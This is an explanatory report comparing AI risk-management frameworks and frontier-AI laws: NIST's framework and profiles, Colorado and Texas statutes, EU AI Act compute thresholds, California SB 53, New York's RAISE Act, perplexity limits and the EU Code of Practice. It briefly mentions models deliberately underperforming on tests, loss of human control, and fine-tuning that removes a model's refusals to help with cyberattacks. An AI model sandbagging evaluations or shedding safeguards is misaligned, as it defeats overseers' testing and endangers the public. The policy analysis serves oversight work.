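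For MANAGE 2.4, the profile's suggestions include setting criteria for deactivation in advance, reporting incidents to whoever has authority to act on them, and telling affected people why the system is off and what they can use instead. The agency could do all of this. However, under a subcategory on fairness, NIST suggests assessing how much of the training data is synthetic (AI-generated). The agency could only ask its vendor, who may not know either.

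NIST acknowledges in the profile that not every action suits every organisation, but someone at the agency would still have to read the actions to find the relevant ones. Reading two hundred actions at ten minutes each would alone take 33 hours, or more than four working days.

*What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this objection to AI guidance in general, including CSET's own earlier guidance. Most guidance claims to be broadly applicable, but its long lists of recommendations assume an organisation with abundant resources. The paper advises small firms to begin with a few steps: assess whether they are ready for AI, set rules for staff, choose a suitable use, limit what the system can do and decide which protections come first. An existing manager can take charge, as long as it is clear who that is.

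The rules for staff rightly come early. According to a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn report cited by CSET, 75% of employees already used AI at work, and 78% of that use was without explicit clearance or guidance from their employer. Among AI users at small and medium-sized firms, 80% brought their own tools. An agency could therefore write a careful profile for its CV tool and still miss the recruiter who pastes CVs into a free chatbot.

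CSET also sees advantages in being small, because managers have a better view of the whole operation, can ask staff and customers directly, and can change course quickly. At the agency, for example, the person who hears an applicant's complaint may sit next to the person who can turn off the ranking.

A firm of twelve people could use the Generative AI Profile to find questions to ask its vendor and a few actions to take itself. It is unlikely to work through the whole document without help. The vendor, which knows how the product works, is more likely to do so.

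### The Berkeley profile for frontier developers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the profile for general-purpose and foundation models (models that other products build on), the outside module mentioned in the first section. Version 1.1, from January 2025, keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds guidance for companies that train the largest models.

The change is clearest where NIST leaves most to the organisation. MAP 1.5 has an organisation determine and document its risk tolerance. The agency could do this in a sentence, but the Berkeley researchers want a model developer to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. They also give high priority to several other steps, including identifying possible misuse, having testers attack the model to look for dangerous capabilities, and releasing it in stages. They say the developer should revisit these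 steps each time it decides whether to start a major stage of training or deployment.

This has some basis in NIST's own text. The 2023 framework recommends that when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation safely stop developing and deploying it until those risks can be managed. The Berkeley profile gives developers a procedure for determining when a system's risks have become unacceptable.

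The profile is also a practical answer to the claim that a general standard cannot specify dangers and tests without burdening small users, since it adds demanding guidance for one kind of developer and no work for the agency. Its weakness is that a university cannot require anyone to use it, and a developer that does use it still sets many of the thresholds itself. Dhiman mentions that others have since proposed a profile for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision.

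### NIST's work in 2025 and 2026

NIST has been revising the framework itself, partly because the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work, and the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still describes version 1.0 as under revision.

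Most of the new work for frontier developers comes from a separate unit within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI writes guidance and tests models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Its agreements with frontier laboratories give it privileged access to models before and after release.

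The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Recent NIST documents therefore refer to "SI", and the centre's abbreviation has become CAISSI. The framework keeps its old name on NIST's landing page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated in September 2026.

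The table gives the latest step in each project.

| Work | Mainly for | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the AI Risk Management Framework | All organisations | In preparation |
| Profile for critical infrastructure | Operators of essential services | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Misuse of dual-use models (AI 800-1) | Frontier developers | Second draft, January 2025 |
| Automated evaluations (AI 800-2) | People who test models | Draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 |
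| Statistics for evaluations (AI 800-3) and monitoring after deployment (AI 800-4) | People who test or monitor AI | Published by March 2026 |
| Evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) | People who test models | First draft, November 2026 |
| Agent security | Developers and deployers of agents | Guidelines announced as forthcoming, March 2026 |
| Responding to incidents with agents | Developers of highly capable agents | Published October 2026 |
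| Control overlays | Security staff | Draft outline, January 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security staff | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

The guidance on misuse concerns "dual-use" models, which have ordinary uses but could also help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The guidance appears to have stalled, since NIST left it out of the evaluation guidelines it listed in March 2026. NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with the related question of "uplift", the amount by which access to AI improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

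NIST received about 400 submissions when it asked the public about agent security. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the National Security Agency. The practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, especially before release or with reduced safeguards. Almost nothing in them would concern the recruitment agency, but a more general project may. NIST's announcement of a report on a May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

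A control overlay resembles a profile, but it adapts a selection from NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls to one kind of use. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A small firm would probably encounter either document through its IT supplier.

Small businesses have received much less from NIST. In November 2025, its page of quick-start guides for them (NIST, 2024) listed four guides, none of which covered AI risk management. Their subjects were cybersecurity, privacy, the protection of sensitive government information and the "NIST Risk Management Framework", an older text about information security with a similar name to the AI framework. U.S. Congress' *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* would require NIST to develop AI resources for small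 firms. The House of Representatives passed it on 23 February 2026. The bill tracker Congress Docket lists its move to the Senate the next day as the last action.

The drafting record suggests that NIST does not expect one document to cover frontier AI. The agency has kept the framework general and published its guidance on dangerous capabilities separately. A small deployer would need a simplified version, which does not yet exist.

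### State laws that reward following the framework

A state legislature can give a voluntary framework legal effect without making it compulsory. It can create a duty and provide that following the framework gives a firm a defence, or counts as evidence that the firm took proper care. A firm that doesn't follow the framework has to defend itself in some other way.

Colorado went furthest with its original AI Act, signed in May 2024, which required deployers to take reasonable care when they used AI for consequential decisions about people, such as hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on the deployer's size and complexity. The Act also exempted deployers with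 fewer than fifty employees from the programme requirement if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions. A twelve-person agency in Denver could have qualified for the exemption, but the frontier developer would have needed a programme if it had used the same tool to screen its job applicants in Colorado.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, the state postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

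The new law does not reward following NIST. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the legislature removed provisions including the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. LawFuel notes that the law still covers employment decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the remaining duties as transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. From January, the agency in Denver would therefore have to keep its notices and records in order, and a NIST profile would help only insofar as it supported that work.

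Texas still has a defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. The Act protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 presumably qualifies. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and must first give the defendant sixty days to fix the violation.

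The defence matters less than it might because the Act prohibits little. It forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent. If the agency's tool marked down parents and nobody at the agency intended that, the agency would probably not need the defence, though other discrimination law could still apply.

The Act does not define substantial compliance with a document made of suggestions. An agency in Texas could keep a short file with the actions it chose, its reasons for leaving out the rest, and dated evidence of its reviews. It could point to NIST's own statement that many actions won't apply to everyone. A frontier developer would have more trouble with that argument, since most of the two hundred actions plausibly apply to a company that trains, sells and monitors a model. It would need evidence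 from many teams and a reason for each significant omission. The statutory words are the same for both, and the difference in effort comes from the profile. (California and New York deal with frontier developers separately, through laws that impose duties on them directly.)

The Texas legislature's defence refers to the most recent version, so it also depends on later federal decisions. The Generative AI Profile's twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impact and information integrity. If NIST extends its current revision to that profile and cuts material on those subjects, compliance in Texas will require less without the state legislature voting on the change.

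### Whether there is anything to enforce

Critics can argue that organisations cannot violate a framework that lets them choose the outcomes, the targets and the pace. MANAGE 2.4 supports this criticism, since it is hard to imagine an organisation with any plan failing it. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many of the same choices open, but a certified organisation must at least justify its omissions to an auditor.

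Defenders reply that firms use the framework because it is flexible. Dhiman describes it as widely adopted and reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Colorado offers some support too. Its law requiring a risk management programme met heavy opposition from industry and never took effect, while the voluntary framework survived. But the evidence on use is weaker than it sounds, because firms declare their own adoption and a count of adopters would include companies that only changed a page on their website. Colorado's experience also doesn't show that firms follow the framework well when nothing requires it.

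The reply is good enough for the agency, which would probably do nothing otherwise and would benefit from two pages of sensible practice even if nobody could enforce them. It is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose mistakes affect people who had no part in choosing its targets.

Others can make a chosen outcome enforceable by specifying the details. An employer could require by contract that the agency be able to turn off the ranking within one working day and test this twice a year, which would make a breach easy to prove. A legislature could similarly require each frontier developer to publish, before releasing a model, its criteria for withdrawing it, and to act when the model meets them. The legislature would first have to decide which developers the rule covers, because NIST's framework does not specify this.

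## How laws decide which developers owe extra duties

A legislature that wants stricter rules for the most dangerous AI has to define who must follow them. It can base the definition on what people use a system for, an organisation's role in supplying or using it, what the model can do, or the company's size. The EU AI Act combines all four. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers base extra duties first on how much computing went into a model and then on the company's revenue.

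Each test covers different organisations. A test based on how AI is used would cover the recruitment agency's CV tool but not the insurer's meeting summaries. A test based on revenue alone would cover the insurer but not the laboratory of forty researchers.

### Four levels for AI systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by use, and bans the practices at the top level. The European Commission lists nine such practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The EU added the ninth in a 2026 amendment. That ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

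High-risk systems are legal but have to meet strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes exam scoring, credit scoring and CV ranking. Article 6 of the Act exempts systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

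At the third level, the main duty is transparency. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are talking to a machine unless it is obvious, and providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Nannini and colleagues place a typical customer service agent at this level, but note that it could become high-risk if a company used it in credit or insurance decisions. Everything else, including the insurer's meeting summaries, is minimal risk, and the Act adds almost no duties for it.

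The levels can overlap. If the CV tool also interviewed applicants by chat, it would be high-risk and would also have to tell them they were talking to a machine. If the software company added a feature that judged from video whether applicants were nervous, it could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. A firm's headcount doesn't change any of these classifications, although the Act lightens some of the resulting duties for smaller firms.

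### A separate track for general-purpose models

Levels based on use don't work well for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list everything that customers will do with it. The Act therefore regulates the model separately from the systems that other firms build on it. For the CV tool, the frontier developer has duties for the model, and the software company has duties for the tool.

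The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Providers of these models have basic duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright.

Providers of models in the higher tier, for systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose to society. A model is in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities under Article 51.

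Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. For example, a company that had wasted most of its computing on a failed method might show that its model performed no better than much older ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the higher tier.

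The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

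Under this power, the Commission could give the small laboratory the same duties as the frontier developer if the laboratory's forty researchers trained an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. The disadvantage is uncertainty, because the laboratory can calculate its compute before training begins but can't predict how the Commission will judge the model. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", a standard that will shift as models improve.

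### How to estimate training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

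At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

| Hypothetical training | Compute (FLOP) | Under the EU AI Act | In California and New York |
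|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose model, with no presumption of systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic-risk model | Below the threshold |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier model |
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | Far too little to make the modifier a model provider | Far too little to make the modifier a frontier developer |

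Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only those. The rule also covers only the main training run. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. This can take a great deal of extra compute, which both the recitals of the AI Act and the California statute count.

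A developer can also calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how busy they were. In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) provides for both this hardware-based approach and one based on the model's architecture.

Developers can plan around the calculation because it is simple. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU's line at about 24 trillion tokens, so a company could stop at 23 trillion to avoid the extra duties and lose very little capability. If the Commission still thought the model dangerous, it would have to use its power of designation to impose those duties.

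### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Few companies train a model from scratch, but many fine-tune one by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the software company behind the CV tool fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of CVs and job advertisements. By the same rule, this takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. If every firm that did this became the provider of a new general-purpose model, thousands of small businesses would owe duties meant for model developers.

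The European Commission set a high threshold to prevent this. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Here the threshold is one-third of 6.3 × 10^24, or 2.1 × 10^24, which is 50,000 times the compute the software company used. To reach it, the company would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens instead of 100 million.

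A modifier may not know the original model's training compute, since developers often keep it secret. In that case, the Commission's guidelines use one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is one-third of 10^23 floating-point operations, still about 800 times the software company's compute.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds two qualifications. The rule applies only to downstream firms, so the original developer cannot use it to present an updated model as a new one. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its modification. However little the software company changed the model, it remains the provider of the CV tool and has to meet the requirements for a high-risk system.

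The weakness of the one-third rule is that it measures compute rather than danger, and a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Someone could fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples so that it no longer refuses to help with a cyberattack, and use far less compute than the software company did. Orrick describes one-third as an "indicative criterion", which leaves the Commission room to treat a smaller change as significant. But anyone who wants to know whether the duties apply to them will probably go by the number.

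### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

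All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which is their policy on dangerous capabilities.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule and has little need for one, because a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model would therefore not take on the original developer's duties.

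New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the original too broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services wide powers to make rules, so some details may still change.

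The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives them as 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. According to Mondaq, the original version defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

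The federal government has tried to displace laws like these but has not succeeded. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and displacing one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

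Members of Congress have drafted such acts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In late October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

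California prepared for that possibility. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", taking federal definitions into account. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

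### What a compute threshold misses

Compute was a reasonable sign of capability while each new model was much larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than their predecessors. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its main training run to continue that trend, but OpenAI broke with it. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

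Anthropic has since provided much stronger evidence. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

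This is a serious problem for the California and New York laws, which attach most duties to frontier models. A company that qualifies as a large frontier developer because of one very large model can therefore release a smaller one without the reports it would otherwise owe. California encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold. McCandlish cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that fell outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold.

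Developers can also pass capability from a large model to a small one through distillation. Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and its developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the AI Act's recitals, generating synthetic training data also counts, which adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The total is still less than half of the EU's threshold, because the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one.

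According to Mondaq, New York's original text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final definition, as Wiley summarises it, refers only to the compute used in training.

None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses after release. A customer can have a model write a hundred answers to a hard question and select the best, which takes about a hundred times as much compute as writing one. This may solve problems that a single answer doesn't, but the model's legal status stays the same. A regulator could hardly include this compute in a threshold, since the developer doesn't know beforehand how much its customers will use.

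Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still prefer thresholds to the alternatives. California's legislature has said it wants a definition that lets developers tell before training whether it covers them, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. Compute does well on the first two. Verification is harder because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, but an auditor could check those figures against records of chips and running time.

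A compute threshold also spares small firms the extra duties without a definition of "small". If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, and training with 10^26 about $140 million. At those prices, the agency will never come near either threshold by accident.

One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic trains more efficiently, and considers that reasonable. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule likely to cover more of its own models. But if algorithms keep improving, any fixed threshold will miss more of the capable models each year,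 and one that keeps falling will eventually cover companies that train ordinary models. The EU's combination of a threshold and designation by the Commission handles this better, provided the Commission is willing to use that power.

### What a revenue threshold misses

The revenue test in California and New York applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it does not cover the insurer. It is meant to reserve the most expensive duties for companies that can afford them, but an AI laboratory can raise and spend a great deal of money before it earns any.

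Suppose investors give the laboratory of forty researchers $200 million, and it spends $140 million training a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. It has no products or revenue. In California it would be a frontier developer and have the basic duties, but it would not have to publish or follow a safety framework. New York's original law would have classified it as a large developer because of its spending on compute. The amended law would not do so until its revenue passed $500 million.

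California's legislature acknowledged the gap in its findings. It wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Under the rule on affiliates, a large company cannot avoid the extra duties by training its models in a subsidiary without revenue, but the gap remains for independent laboratories.

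The case for the revenue test is that safety frameworks, outside evaluations and regular risk assessments need staff and money. This is a good reason to reduce the paperwork for companies with less revenue, but a poor reason to exempt them from having a framework. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to write down which capabilities it would consider too dangerous to release. New York's original test, based on compute spending, would have identified such companies more accurately.

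### Perplexity and tests of capability

If compute is a poor sign of what a model can do, regulators might measure something closer to its abilities. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures with the proposal.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester looks at the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that probability is typically one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A better model might score 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

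Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind on 30 November, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These proposals are for pacing development, and nobody has written them into law, but a legislature could use the same measurements to decide which models bring extra duties.

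The main advantage of perplexity over compute is that it accounts for better algorithms. A developer that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute would still reach the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

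Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two problems that Anthropic sees in such a limit. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model aims its developers did not intend. They could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

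Published data show that models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A law with a perplexity threshold would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 alike.

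Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. He estimated how scores on Epoch AI's capability index depended on perplexity and release date for 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models of this type. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, particularly if companies under a cap put all their effort into other methods.

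Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear useless. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to find, and a developer might have good reasons to change how its model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a competent third party can inspect the training methods and data. They also think such a party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, which would answer Pachocki's own concern that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare.

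Perplexity is also worse than compute at providing the early certainty that California wants. A developer can forecast a model's perplexity, but it learns the true figure only after it has paid to train the model.

The remaining option is to test what models can do. McCandlish argues that regulators should consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. An index such as Epoch AI's would reflect gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms, but a single score combines abilities with very different implications for safety. A model could score well because it is good at mathematics and be no help to someone planning a cyberattack. Tests of specific dangers avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and somebody has to decide which models to test. Regulators can still use training compute to help them decide, as long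 as they can also require tests of a model below the compute threshold.

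## What frontier duties contain that general standards leave out

A developer whose model is covered by the frontier rules in the EU, California or New York has duties that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's general framework do not spell out. It must test for specific dangers, decide before release what level of dangerous capability it will accept, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to a public authority. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, sets out these duties in the most detail.

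The chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. With so few companies in mind, they could be far more specific than a committee writing for every organisation that uses AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

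### From safety framework to release decision

Under the Code, a developer first writes a frontier safety framework. The framework sets out when the developer will run quick tests during a model's development, which levels of risk it distinguishes, what safeguards each level calls for and who is responsible. The developer also has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days of approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and record what has changed and why.

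The next step is to identify risks. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, describes how to look for risks without naming any, so a bakery can use it as easily as a laboratory. The Code also prescribes a search, covering public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it adds four risks that every signatory has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
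- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of human control over a model

A developer can't drop one of these risks just because it seems remote. It has to write scenarios for each, describing how the harm might come about.

Suppose the frontier developer is checking whether its new model could help attackers break into computer networks. It starts with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and what competing models can do. It then tests the model, works out the steps an attacker could take to cause harm with it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

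The rules for the tests are much more demanding than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Testers have to match the skill and tools of the attackers in the scenario, because a model that fails when asked once may succeed with better prompts and hacking software. They also have to allow for the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, and enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most tests. The tests must also include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of tasks will not reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for.

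The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must have defined measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin. Suppose the developer uses 100 hacking tasks and sets its tiers at 30, 60 and 85 tasks solved. The new model solves 54. Tests of earlier models understated their abilities by up to 8 tasks, because users later found better ways to prompt them. Adding those 8 as a margin gives 62, so the developer treats the model as having reached the second tier and applies the safeguards planned for that tier.

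If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Each developer still sets its own limits, as under ISO/IEC 42001, because the Code doesn't supply the numbers 30, 60 and 85. But a signatory to the Code has to justify its tiers in writing and explain how they keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can read the explanation. ISO/IEC 42001 could have included a similar requirement for producers of general-purpose models.

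Before release, the developer also sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report gives the reasons for releasing it, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and the test results. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can check the developer's interpretation of the scores. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months.

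### Safeguards, security and incidents

Safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them and suit the way the developer releases the model. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own computers can filter requests, monitor users and give vetted customers access first. If the laboratory of forty researchers published its model for download, it would have to rely instead on measures such as removing dangerous material from the training data. It would also have to test whether a user could undo those measures with a little further training.

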